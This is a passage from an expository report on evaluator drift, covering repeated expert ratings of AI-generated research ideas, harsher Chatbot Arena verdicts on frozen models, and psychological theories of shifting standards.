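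Even an ICC of 0.586 may overstate how consistent the scientists were. People in different research groups had different anchor items, so the "true" variance includes both differences between ideas and stable differences between people. A professor who gives everything 8 and a colleague who gives everything 4 would both look perfectly reliable, although neither can tell a good idea from a bad one. The ICC therefore doesn't show how consistently one person would rank several ideas, which is closer to what the judge had to learn.

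Zhang and colleagues also calculated the ICC without the people whose ratings of the anchor item had changed unusually much. Removing one person raised it from 0.586 to 0.671, and removing four raised it to 0.738. But excluding the people who contradicted themselves most is bound to make the rest look more consistent, so the figure for all 63 is the fairest.

Ratings of single dimensions were no steadier. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalize large differences more than small ones, was 0.628 for acceptability and 0.602 for originality, but only 0.287 for implicational explicitness and 0.285 for clarity. Low figures can occur even when people rate carefully. If nearly all the anchor items were clearly written, their true clarity would vary little, and a few one-point changes would be enough to lower kappa.

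Experts also disagree with each other about research ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalyzed 98 research proposals, each with two to four expert ratings. When the researchers repeatedly split each proposal's ratings in half, the correlation between the halves was only 0.123 for feasibility.

Noisy ratings limit how well any judge can appear to do. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) argues that an automated method can't be expected to agree with one expert more than experts agree with each other. That limit is a little too strict, because a judge without random errors can agree with an expert more closely than a second noisy rater can. If a set of ratings has a reliability of 0.586, a judge that predicted the true scores perfectly would correlate with those ratings at √0.586 ≈ 0.77. The fitted judge's 0.320 was far below that, so the scientists' inconsistency explains only part of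 its weak agreement.

### Stable weights and unstable scores

The scientists' scores moved around, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each dimension counted. They modeled overall quality roughly like this:

overall quality = c + w₁ × originality + w₂ × effectiveness + … + w₈ × clarity

They then tested whether any of the eight weights differed between the waves. After correction for multiple tests, the smallest p-value was 0.212.

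A scientist can change her score for an idea even if her priorities, and so her weights, stay the same. Suppose she cares only about originality and effectiveness, each point for either adds 1.5 to overall quality, and her c is 0. In the first wave, she gives an idea 3 for originality and 2 for effectiveness, so its overall quality is 7.5. Three weeks later, the same idea seems less original to her. She gives it 2 for originality and still 2 for effectiveness, so its overall quality falls to 6. If she had instead become more lenient about everything, c would have risen and the weights would have stayed the same.

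In the EvalGen study, some developers added criteria while they were grading. The scientists' survey covered only eight dimensions, so a new concern might show up as a changed weight only if it was one of those eight. If a scientist had started to worry about the cost of an experiment, for example, part of that worry might have appeared under implementability, and the rest would have looked like random variation.

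The survey's design may also partly explain why the weights were stable. People rated the eight dimensions and overall quality in the same sitting, and someone who likes an idea may rate it higher on everything. That would make the dimensions relate to the overall score in a similar way in both waves. With 63 people, the test could also have missed modest changes. The result is good evidence against a wholesale change of priorities, but it doesn't rule out changes in some people's priorities.

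It also suggests that the scientists' ratings contained something useful for the judge to learn. The researchers' original weights gave paradigm relatedness a quarter of the total, but it had almost no connection with the scientists' overall scores once the other dimensions were taken into account (P = 0.670). Fitting a judge to the scientists' ratings could correct that weight, and the correction should still have been valid in the second wave.

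### Subtracting the rise in the unchanged idea

The AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave than in the first, but the anchor items, whose wording had not changed, also rose, by 0.44 points. The higher scores for the AI-generated ideas therefore don't by themselves show that the fitted judge, which had picked the second set, succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the thing a team is trying to improve and subtracts the change, over the same period, in something the team left alone:

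| | Change from first to second wave |
|---|---|
| AI-generated ideas | +0.29 |
| Unchanged idea | +0.44 |
| Difference | −0.15 |

The difference is −0.156 when calculated from unrounded figures. After the correction, the ideas chosen by the fitted judge were, if anything, slightly worse than the earlier ones. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.766 to 0.454, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about three quarters of a point to a gain of almost half a point.

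The subtraction is fair only if, without the new judge, ratings of the AI-generated ideas would have risen by the same amount as ratings of the anchor items. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this the parallel trends assumption. It could easily fail here, because everyone had already seen the anchor item and people may rate familiar ideas more highly. More than half of the second wave's AI-generated ideas were new to them, so familiarity wouldn't have raised the ratings of those ideas, and subtracting the full 0.44 points would hide some of a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of familiarity.

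It is also uncertain whether the scientists became more lenient. A rise of 0.44 points would not be unusual if their average standard had stayed the same (P = 0.121), and its 95% interval, about −0.1 to 1.0, includes zero.

The rise depends heavily on a few people. When the researchers left out the person with the largest change, the rise shrank from 0.44 to 0.31. To make that much difference among 63 people, that person must have raised the rating by eight or nine points out of ten. Without that person, ratings of the AI-generated ideas and the anchor items rose by almost the same amount, so the corrected difference was close to zero.

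In another analysis, of 57 people, the researchers removed more of those with large changes. Ratings of the anchor items rose by a statistically significant 0.61 points, and the corrected difference was −0.333, with an interval from −0.861 to 0.194. None of these analyses found a significant gain or loss after the correction. The size of the drift, and whether it is significant, depends on whom the researchers leave out. Even its direction may not carry over to other settings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that verdicts on unchanged models became harsher on a public website where people compare chatbots.

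### Whether the gains were transient

In the first wave, the fitted judge's agreement with existing ratings improved. The scientists rated its full selection of ideas only in the second wave, and those ratings showed no improvement in quality after the correction. Zhang and colleagues therefore had no evidence that the judge picked better ideas by the scientists' first-wave standard, so the study didn't observe a gain in quality that later disappeared.

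Greater leniency also couldn't have made the judge's choices worse, because the judge only ranked ideas. If scientists add 0.44 points to every idea's score, the order stays the same, and so do the best six. Leniency would be a problem for a judge that used a fixed cutoff, such as passing every idea predicted to score at least 7, because people would now give a 7 to slightly weaker ideas. A change in the weights could have made this judge's ranking out of date, but the researchers found no sign of one.

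The researchers also cite a significantly weaker correlation between the fitted judge's scores and people's scores for the second wave's ideas. A uniform rise in scores can't explain this either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The correlation could fall if some people became more lenient and others harsher, but there are two more ordinary explanations.

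First, the researchers had fitted the judge to first-wave ratings, and models nearly always do better on the data used to fit them. Second, the second wave's ideas were chosen for their high scores from the judge, and differences are harder to predict among similar ideas. In a simple linear model, if the selection halved the spread of the judge's scores, a correlation of 0.32 would fall to about 0.17 without any change in the scientists. The researchers had also selected the first wave's ideas, but with different weights, so those ideas' scores under the new weights probably varied more.

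The study was also too small to rule out a useful improvement. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.85 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Because 2.78 of the six ideas were the same in both waves, the other 3.22 would have had to be about 1.6 points better than the ones they replaced to produce that gain (0.85 × 6 / 3.22). Few teams would expect that much from reweighting the scores of a judge that accounts for a tenth of the variation in people's ratings.

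Much of the uncertainty came from having only one anchor item per person, a limit Zhang and colleagues set so that more people would finish the survey. With four anchor items each and independent errors, the uncertainty in their average rise would have been half as large. The AI-generated ideas that appeared in both waves, about 175 across the 63 participants, could help. Changes in their scores would show whether leniency also affected these ideas.

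A comparison group in the second wave would have been better still. The researchers could have picked three of each person's ideas with the original weights and three with the fitted ones, then mixed them together. Each scientist would have rated both kinds in the same sitting, by her standard that day, so any overall leniency would have raised both sets of ratings. The difference between the sets would have measured the benefit of fitting the judge, without an anchor item or an assumption about trends.

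### One round of ratings as a target

The study shows that one round of ratings is an unreliable target for a judge. The ratings have a typical error of 1.6 points, so a judge that differs from a scientist's score by a point or two may be closer to the score she would give next time. This matters less when a team fits a handful of weights to a few hundred ratings, because random errors partly cancel out. It is a serious problem when a team edits the judge prompt to remove individual disagreements, because some of those edits will fit the judge to random error.

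If the head of support at the online shop relabeled a sample of her replies, as Chrome for Developers suggests, she could also see how much of the judge's disagreement with her was worth fixing. Averaging two ratings of the same item would make the ratings more reliable. If one rating has an ICC of 0.586 and the errors in the two ratings are independent, their average has a reliability of about 2 × 0.586 / (1 + 0.586) ≈ 0.74.

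The other finding that holds up is that a rise in ratings after a change doesn't by itself show that the change caused it. Without the anchor items, Zhang and colleagues would have seen only a rise of 0.29 points with a new judge and a new set of ideas, which many teams would report as progress. But ratings of the anchor ideas, which hadn't changed, rose at least as much, and that rise can't be attributed to the new judge, whether it came from drift, familiarity or chance. The head of support has the same problem if the shop's replies average 6.2 in March and 6.5 in April after an update to the bot. In April, she can mix unlabeled old replies in with the new ones and compare the scores she gives them on the same day.

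## Chatbot Arena: harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The Duke study had one anchor item per scientist, and a few people could change its results. Chen and colleagues used far more data, 1,260,967 votes that visitors to a public website cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of language models whose versions were fixed. Voters rejected both answers more and more often over those months. When they preferred one answer in 2024, they chose the stronger model's about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

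LMSYS, a research organization, ran the website Chatbot Arena. Visitors typed a prompt, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and voted. The site named the models only after the vote, so a model's reputation couldn't affect the verdict. LMSYS used the votes to rank the models. People had cast more than 240,000 votes by the time Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the site in *Chatbot Arena*.

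### Four votes and a threshold

Visitors can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The first two votes are relative verdicts, because they only rank one answer above the other. "Both are bad" is an absolute verdict on the two answers together. A tie is ambiguous, since the answers could be equally excellent or equally mediocre. A similar platform, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, replaces the tie with "both good", so its voters have to say whether evenly matched answers are acceptable.

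Chen and colleagues describe the vote with a simple model. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and let r be her acceptance threshold. She votes that both are bad when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer. Suppose the answers seem to her to be worth 6 and 4 out of 10. If her threshold is 5, she votes for the first. If it is 7, she votes that both are bad, although she still prefers the first.

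Voters can choose "both are bad" more often for the same two models for three reasons. They may raise their threshold, or they may read more closely and notice more faults, which lowers q. Chen and colleagues call a voter pickier in either case. The answers may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the voter, such as harder prompts or a change in how the site runs the models.

### Comparing each pair of models with itself

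Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than in March, so they left out 23 model names that could refer to a changing model. They kept 33 dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models whose makers had published a fixed set of weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). They call these models frozen.

The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. But the models improved a lot over that time. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. If voters had kept the same standard and asked similar questions, they should have rejected fewer answers.

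The site-wide share of votes that reject both answers can fall even when it rises for every pair of models. Suppose voters reject both answers from a weak pair 30% of the time and from a strong pair 10% of the time. In January, the weak pair gets 800 votes and the strong pair 200, so the overall share is 26%. By June, both pairs' shares have risen by eight percentage points, to 38% and 18%, but the strong pair now gets 800 of the 1,000 votes, so the overall share has fallen to 22%.

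To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues used a regression that compares each pair only with itself:

BothBad = α_p + β × months + γ × prompt features + ε

BothBad is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. Each pair of models, p, has its own starting level, α_p, which accounts for how good the two models are, so the monthly change, β, comes only from changes in verdicts on the same pair. The main version leaves out the prompt features.

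The share averaged 17.1% and rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The standard error allows for correlation among votes on the same pair or in the same week.

The main estimate of 1.71 points a month is too high for the whole period, however. At that rate, the share would have risen almost 26 points in the 15 months from May 2023 to August 2024, but the month-by-month estimates show a rise of 17.8 points, or about 1.2 points a month. Votes from 2024 make up 92% of the total, and half of all votes were on pairs that the site had tested for about two months or less, so the main estimate mostly combines short stretches of 2024. For the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

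For fourteen pairs of models, the log has at least 50 votes from before November 2023 and at least 50 more from February 2024 onward. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for every one of these pairs, and the overall share went up from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. If the share had been equally likely to rise or fall for each pair, the chance of it rising in all fourteen would be about 1 in 16,000. The pairs share some models and voters, so the true odds are less extreme, but the increase is still hard to doubt.

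The threshold model gives a rough estimate of the size of this change. If the quality of the better answer is normally distributed across votes, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.3 standard deviations to increase rejections from 15.5% to 23.3%. A fairly small change in standards can therefore increase rejections by half.

### Which model won

The extra rejections came almost entirely out of decisive votes, those for one of the two answers. Here are the monthly changes in percentage points:

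| | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

To decide which model was stronger, Chen and colleagues gave each one a rating based on its results against all its opponents. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their ratings:

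P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points implies a 64% chance of winning. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that these ratings make contests between closely related models look too even. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 won 65% of the decisive votes against the smaller one, while their results against other models implied 60%. Correcting for this hardly changed the models' ranking, so the error should rarely affect which of two models counts as stronger.

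The stronger model won about two thirds of decisive votes. That share changed little over the 7.4 months of 2024 (95% interval for the change, −1.9 to +1.9 points), while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. If voters had started clicking carelessly, the stronger model's share should have moved toward 50%.

The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onward it stayed between 4 and 6 points below that level. Only about 105,000 of the votes date from 2023, and the earliest ones cover a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. But because of it, the evidence for stable relative verdicts comes from 2024 alone. The share also pools many pairs of models, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

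Chen and colleagues point out that a higher threshold would not necessarily leave the share flat. Suppose that on difficult questions the stronger model usually wins with a barely adequate answer. A stricter voter would reject both answers to many of those questions, and the stronger model would lose some of those wins. The flat share in 2024 suggests that the votes that became rejections were otherwise much like those that remained.

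A ranking based on relative verdicts can't show whether voters have become harder to satisfy. LMArena (2025), as Chatbot Arena was later called, explains that only the differences between its scores matter, so it fixes one old model's score at 1,114 and measures the others from there. The site, now called Arena, reports that the average score of its top five models has risen from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. That rise measures how much better the newer models are than the older ones, and it would be the same if voters had come to find every answer a little worse.

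Rejections can still affect the size of the rating gaps. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, like a tie. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and these make up 64% of all votes. Its score is 0.64 × 0.667 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61, which corresponds to a lead of about 75 points. If decisive votes fall to 50%, its score is about 0.58 and its lead shrinks to about 59 points, even though it still wins two thirds of decisive votes.

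### Harder prompts

People may ask harder questions as they learn what chatbots can do, and then reject more answers without changing their standards. The vote log leaves out the text of the prompts and answers, so nobody can check this by reading them. It does include each prompt's language, whether the prompt involved code or math, and seven difficulty tags, such as whether the prompt required problem solving. LMSYS had one language model assign the tags to all the prompts afterwards, so each tag should mean the same thing in 2023 and 2024.

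When Chen and colleagues controlled for these features, the monthly rise fell only from 1.71 points to 1.63. Also controlling for prompt length and whether the conversation had several turns lowered it to 1.57. On easy, single-turn English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points. Across the seven most common languages, the rise was at least 1.5 points in each and reached 3.75 in Korean.

The tags are crude, though, because a school exercise and a research question can both count as problem solving. The best check would be to follow identical prompts, but the closest thing in the log is a flag for prompts that people submitted very often. On those, the rise was 1.61 points with a standard error of 0.96, so the confidence interval includes zero. The flagged prompts could also have changed from month to month.

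Chen and colleagues also calculated that, under their preferred assumption, the unrecorded features of prompts would have to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. That assumption favors their conclusion, because under it a full description of every prompt would explain only 2.6% of the variation in verdicts on a pair, and the recorded features already explain 2.0%. If a full description could explain 10%, unrecorded features as important as the recorded ones would cut the trend to 0.98 points a month, and at 23% they would remove it entirely. Harder prompts could therefore account for a fair part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

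### Changes to the models and the website

A frozen model can still behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 frozen models and found that only eight had stable answer lengths. Answers from gpt-4-0125-preview became about 4% shorter each month. Those from llama-3-70b-instruct became about 6% longer, although that model's weights could not have changed. Different prompts could have caused some of this, but the way the models were run may also have changed.

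The rise in rejections also appears among the models with stable lengths, at a lower rate:

| Votes included | Monthly rise, in points | Average share "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 17.1% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 13.0% |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 | 23.2% |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9% |
| Easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 | 14.7% |
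| Pairs with votes over six months or more | 1.10 | 12.4% |

The lower rates are less concerning than they look because the monthly rise is 9% to 11% of the average share in every row. When voters seldom reject a pair, fewer of its answers lie just above their threshold, so raising the threshold by the same amount may produce fewer new rejections. However, the rise was about the same for the strongest third of pairs as for the weakest, so this pattern doesn't always hold.

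LMSYS also altered the code of the voting page 56 times during the period, and eleven of those changes were large. A new layout could make people use the "both are bad" button more, but the increase should be sudden. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the trend only between changes. It was 2.61 points a month between large changes and 1.03 between changes of any size. The shifts at the eleven large changes were no bigger on average than those at 36 comparison dates, and the only two that were statistically significant were decreases.

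On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, the share of rejections on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points, which equals five months of the overall trend. The cause is unknown, but the jump was too sudden to be a gradual change in standards. Traffic also rose, from about 5,800 votes a day to 7,500, and a new top-rated model had just arrived. The main finding doesn't depend on that week, because the trend without it is 1.56 points a month. But the share also jumped by 5 points in May, when GPT-4o arrived, so the rise was less steady than a monthly average suggests.

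### New voters and returning voters

The average verdict could become harsher without any individual becoming stricter if enthusiasts voted in 2023 and sceptics joined later. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared earlier and later votes by the same people, using 24,508 voters who had voted over a period of at least a month. The same voter's rejections of frozen pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. When they also required the same voter to have judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, although this is based on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

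A "voter" in the log is a network address, which LMSYS scrambled before releasing the data. Everyone in an office or a student residence may share one address. If a lenient person votes from it in March and a strict colleague in June, they appear in the log as one voter who became stricter. Such changes would have to go in the same direction at a great many addresses to produce the result, but they could account for some of it.

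Later newcomers were also harsher. When Chen and colleagues counted only the first recorded vote from each address, rejections rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. By August 2024, a first vote on the same pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than in May 2023. These voters had no earlier votes on record, so most of them probably brought their standards from using chatbots elsewhere. Later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people.

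Some of these newcomers were probably regular visitors with a new IP address, for example after moving house or changing internet provider, but their effect should be modest. In any given month, votes from addresses with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections than votes from addresses with fewer. Even if every newcomer in August 2024 had been a regular, that difference would explain less than a quarter of the 11.6 points.

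The newcomers complicate the link with criteria drift, which by definition comes from grading outputs. When Chen and colleagues controlled for how many votes each person had already cast, the same-voter rise fell from 1.90 points a month to 1.50, so most of it was related to the passage of time and not to how much grading people had done on the site. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make people harsher in the next. They may have learned to expect more while using chatbots at work, but the log doesn't record that. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so we can't use the data to separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

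### A higher threshold or a closer look

A voter who starts looking up citations may reject an answer because it cites a paper that doesn't exist. She has become more attentive but not stricter, whereas a voter who now wants a summary of every cited paper has raised her threshold. The log records the same vote for both, without their reasons.

People may also have changed how they use the "both are bad" button. The threshold model assumes that voters press it whenever neither answer is acceptable, but someone who reads two bad jokes can instead vote for the less bad one. LMSYS added the button on 29 April 2023, two days before the study period begins. If people gradually got into the habit of using it, that could explain why rejections rose and decisive votes fell, even if no one's standards changed. Later newcomers were harsher in their first votes, which counts against this explanation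 unless they had picked up the habit elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues suggest showing people answers with known faults to see whether they notice more of the faults over time. They also suggest an experiment in which some people use a stronger AI and others a weaker one, and then both groups rate the same saved answers. Finally, researchers could ask people which answer in every pair is better and whether each one is acceptable, so that people who vote for one answer can still report that neither is good enough.

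### Correcting the verdicts with frozen pairs

Whatever made the verdicts harsher affected nearly all the frozen models. Eighteen of them had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more, and for seventeen of these, rejections rose significantly in pairs that included the model. The average rise was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

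Chen and colleagues tested whether the other models could reveal the error. For each of the eighteen, they did the following:

1. They set aside every pair that included the model.
2. They used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much harsher the verdicts were in each month.
3. They subtracted that amount from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. They measured whatever trend was left.

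This subtraction is like the one in the Duke study, but it uses other models' pairs instead of the repeated research idea. Across the eighteen models, the correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

The correction removes anything that affects all the pairs equally, including harder prompts or a new page layout. Its success is therefore good evidence against separate faults in seventeen models, but it isn't evidence that the voters were responsible. The correction also subtracts the same number of points from every model, which could be too much for a model whose answers people almost never reject, because its share has less room to rise.

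The Duke scientists rated the same text twice. On Chatbot Arena, the models stayed the same but the prompts were new each time. Chen and colleagues note that fixed prompts with fixed answers would be a stricter reference.

The head of support could mix last year's replies in with the new ones and also have last year's bot answer a few of this year's emails. The old bot's pass rate on those emails would reflect both her standard and any change in the emails. Suppose she passed 80% of the old bot's replies last year. Now she passes 75% of those same replies, 70% of the old bot's replies to new emails, and 74% of the new bot's. The new bot is four points better than the old one on the same emails, even though its pass rate is lower than the old bot's was last year. About five points of the old bot's ten-point fall come from her stricter standard and the other five from harder emails.

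She might not want to remove the drift from every report. If customers now expect more than they did a year ago, the uncorrected 74% better reflects how satisfied they are. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and corrected figures.

### Votes since August 2024

The log ends on 14 August 2024, and later figures show the opposite trend. Gostev (2026) used the site's own data on contests between its top 25 models in a talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?* Voters rejected both answers 17 to 20% of the time before reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, arrived. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released the first of these, o1, and most recently to about 9%. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller project with the same four voting options, visitors to a research conference and its website rejected both answers in 129 of 1,291 votes, or 10%.

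These figures don't show that people's standards have stopped rising, because the top 25 models of 2026 are not those of 2024. Models may have improved faster than standards rose, or standards may have levelled off. Gostev thinks expectations have continued to shift and people now ask harder questions. To find out, researchers would have to track pairs of unchanged models through the later votes, as Chen and colleagues did with the earlier ones.

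The public data allow only part of this. LMArena released about 140,000 votes cast from April to July 2025, this time with the full text of the prompts and answers. The votes cover little more than three months, and partway through, the site introduced a new interface that lets people continue a conversation after voting. If they rejected both answers, the next two models are each given one of the rejected answers as context. That could make a second rejection more likely, so a fair comparison would use only the first vote in each conversation.

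An earlier release may be more useful for checking the study. Bakshi and colleagues note that it contains the answers for about 106,000 votes from June to August 2024, which overlap with the end of the log. Researchers could use it to see whether the prompts became harder in the last months of the study, when the verdicts were harshest.

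## What changed in each case and why

Chatbot Arena's voters became harsher over 15 months, while the developers who used EvalGen revised their criteria in under 40 minutes. These changes may come from the same process or be largely unrelated. The table compares them with the other main studies.

| Study | Who graded | What stayed the same | Over how long | What moved | How firm the evidence is |
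|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Nine machine learning experts | 200 web pages | Four weeks | Labels, with a one-sided shift for six experts | Firm for the labels, weaker for the concept behind them |
| Shankar and colleagues | Nine developers | The task, for most of them | Up to 40 minutes | Criteria and their meaning, for five developers | Firm that it happens, weak on how often |
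| *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* | Ten experts and ten lay users | The prompts | About 25 minutes per scenario | Written criteria | Firm for additions, but extra time to think may explain some |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 crowd workers | 200 items | Two weeks | About a quarter of labels | Firm for hard items, cause unknown |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | 25 experts and non-experts | 30 dialogues and the written definitions | About three weeks | Which influence techniques people saw | Fairly firm, but practice may explain it |
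| The BITE study | Eight chatbot users | The chatbot's answers | About two days | Ratings, mostly for the worse | Weak in the numbers, better in the interviews |
| Zhang and colleagues | 63 scientists | One research idea each | About three weeks | Individual scores | Firm for inconsistency, weak for a shared drift |
| Chen and colleagues | Website visitors | Model versions, but not prompts | 15 months | Share of "both are bad" votes | Firm for harsher verdicts, cause open |

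The studies with the most reliable numbers provide the least evidence about why grading changed. Chatbot Arena has over a million votes but no explanations for them, while the EvalGen and BITE studies have good explanations from fewer than ten people each.

### Six kinds of change

At least six things could produce results like these. A grader may add a criterion, interpret an existing one differently, or change how much weight each one gets. She may also move her acceptance threshold, learn something new about the output, or grade inconsistently.

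The evidence is most direct for added criteria, because the developers and dietitians said or wrote what they were adding. It is less clear how many of these criteria were new to them and how many they had only forgotten to mention. Nobody has measured how many verdicts the additions would reverse.

The best example of a reread criterion comes from two developers in the EvalGen study, who first wanted all the entities to be proper nouns and later wanted most of them to be. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators also changed how they applied fixed definitions, though they may have been correcting early mistakes. Their free-text answers suggest a modest change. When they described what might happen if someone gave in to the influence, 335 descriptions moved from a definite outcome toward a possible one, and 74 moved the other way. The difference is too large to be chance, but Markiewicz and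 colleagues conclude that people were mostly enriching or refining their answers, not changing their basic concepts.

The Chatbot Arena votes could reflect either a higher threshold, which is the more obvious explanation, or closer scrutiny of the answers. No study in the table measures the threshold separately. Even the move from "all" to "most" could count as a lower threshold rather than a new reading of the criterion, since the developers were accepting outputs with more mistakes.

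The evidence is weakest for changes in how much weight people gave each criterion. Only the scientists' study tested for this, and it found no significant change. Some experts who used the scoring tool Attune asked it to weigh criteria differently, but they may have been correcting the tool rather than changing their minds.

New knowledge is easy to recognize in a single case, such as the BITE participant who learned that a workplace policy had been repealed, but a study of eight people is too small to show how common it is. Inconsistency is the best measured, with data from the crowd workers and the scientists, and some is probably present in every row of the table.

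### Minutes and months

In 40 minutes, a developer sees faults that are new to her and decides what she thinks of them. Over 15 months, a person may use several new chatbots at work and come to expect more from all of them. Either change could lead someone to grade the same output more harshly. Reading more outputs before labeling should help with unfamiliar faults, but it does nothing about rising expectations.

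Some evidence suggests that the slow change isn't just many fast ones added together. Chen and colleagues checked whether voters became harsher right after seeing a strong model. With each additional 100 rating points for the better model in the previous comparison, the next vote was 0.11 percentage points less likely to be "both are bad" (standard error 0.09). The figure was 0.25 points when they compared each voter only with themselves, so a strong model made the next verdict slightly milder, if anything. The scientists' study had a similar result on a much smaller scale. The quality of the ideas a person had just rated didn't significantly predict the score of the anchor item that followed.

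No study follows the same graders from their first ten outputs through a year of work, so nobody knows whether or when one process replaces the other. Psychologists have three older explanations for shifting standards, and these explanations differ on this point.

### Adaptation-level theory

Harry Helson, an American psychologist, developed adaptation-level theory in the 1940s to explain why the same object can seem heavy at one time and light at another. In his best-known experiments, people lifted a series of small weights and rated each one on a scale from very light to very heavy. When they also lifted a much heavier weight each time, they rated the same small weights as lighter.

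Helson proposed that people judge things against a neutral point, the adaptation level A. It is a weighted geometric mean of the things they are judging (X), the background (B) and what remains of earlier experience (R):

A = X^p × B^q × R^r, where p + q + r = 1

Suppose the small weights average 300 grams and the heavy one is 900 grams, with p = 0.75, q = 0.25 and r = 0 (invented values). Then A = 300^0.75 × 900^0.25 ≈ 395 grams, up from 300 without the heavy weight. Adding the heavy weight therefore moves a 350-gram weight from the heavy side of neutral to the light side.

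Later experiments have produced this kind of contrast many times, but psychologists have argued about what it means. S. S. Stevens objected that people may feel the weights as before and only use the words differently, just as someone might speak of a large mouse and a small elephant. Similarly, a voter who calls two answers bad may notice more faults than she used to, or she may now use "bad" to mean "bad for a chatbot in 2024".

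For AI outputs, the theory predicts that people will judge an unchanged output more harshly as the others they see improve, and more kindly if the others get worse. Chatbot Arena fits this well, since verdicts became harsher for nearly all the unchanged models. Newcomers were already harsher when they arrived, presumably because they had used good chatbots elsewhere. Verdicts also didn't jump after a single strong model appeared, which fits because one more answer hardly changes the average of the many a person has seen. But any other influence that grew steadily over those months would also fit these results.

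Even if graders' standards reflect all their past experience, those standards can change quickly on an unfamiliar task. If every output counted equally, the eleventh would add a tenth to a grader's experience, but the 1,001st would add only a thousandth. The developers in the EvalGen study had little experience with their task, so their standards could have adjusted to the model's usual performance within minutes. The two who relaxed their proper-noun rule did so after seeing many outputs that broke it.

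The scientists' ratings are a weaker match. The scientists rated the human-written anchor ideas well above the AI-generated ideas. After a first round made up mostly of weaker ideas, their adaptation level should therefore have fallen, and the anchor ideas should have looked better. Ratings of the anchor ideas did rise, but chance or familiarity could explain the increase.

Standards can also shift for reasons unrelated to adaptation. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an online labor market in which average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. The theory also explains little about new criteria. It describes how a neutral point moves along an existing scale, such as heaviness, whereas a developer who starts to care about hashtags has added a new scale.

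### Prevalence-induced concept change

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue. The students decided whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The other students saw the same mix throughout, and their answers did not change.

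The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

In the last of their seven studies, the closest to grading AI outputs, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If graders behave the same way, improving a support bot would lead them to call milder faults bad, which would hide part of the improvement.

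One explanation is range–frequency theory, which says that people judge an item partly by its place between the extremes and partly by its rank among the others. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe how this would produce the effect. In its simplest form,

judgment = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (share of items ranked below it)

Suppose the shop's replies range in badness from 0 to 10, with half above 5 and an even spread on each side of 5. A reply with a badness of 4 is 0.4 of the way along the range, and 40% of replies are less bad. With w = 0.5, its judged badness is 0.4, so it passes if the head of support calls anything above 0.5 bad. Then the bot improves, and only 10% of replies are above 5. Now 72% of replies are less bad than this one, so its judged badness is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.56, and it fails.

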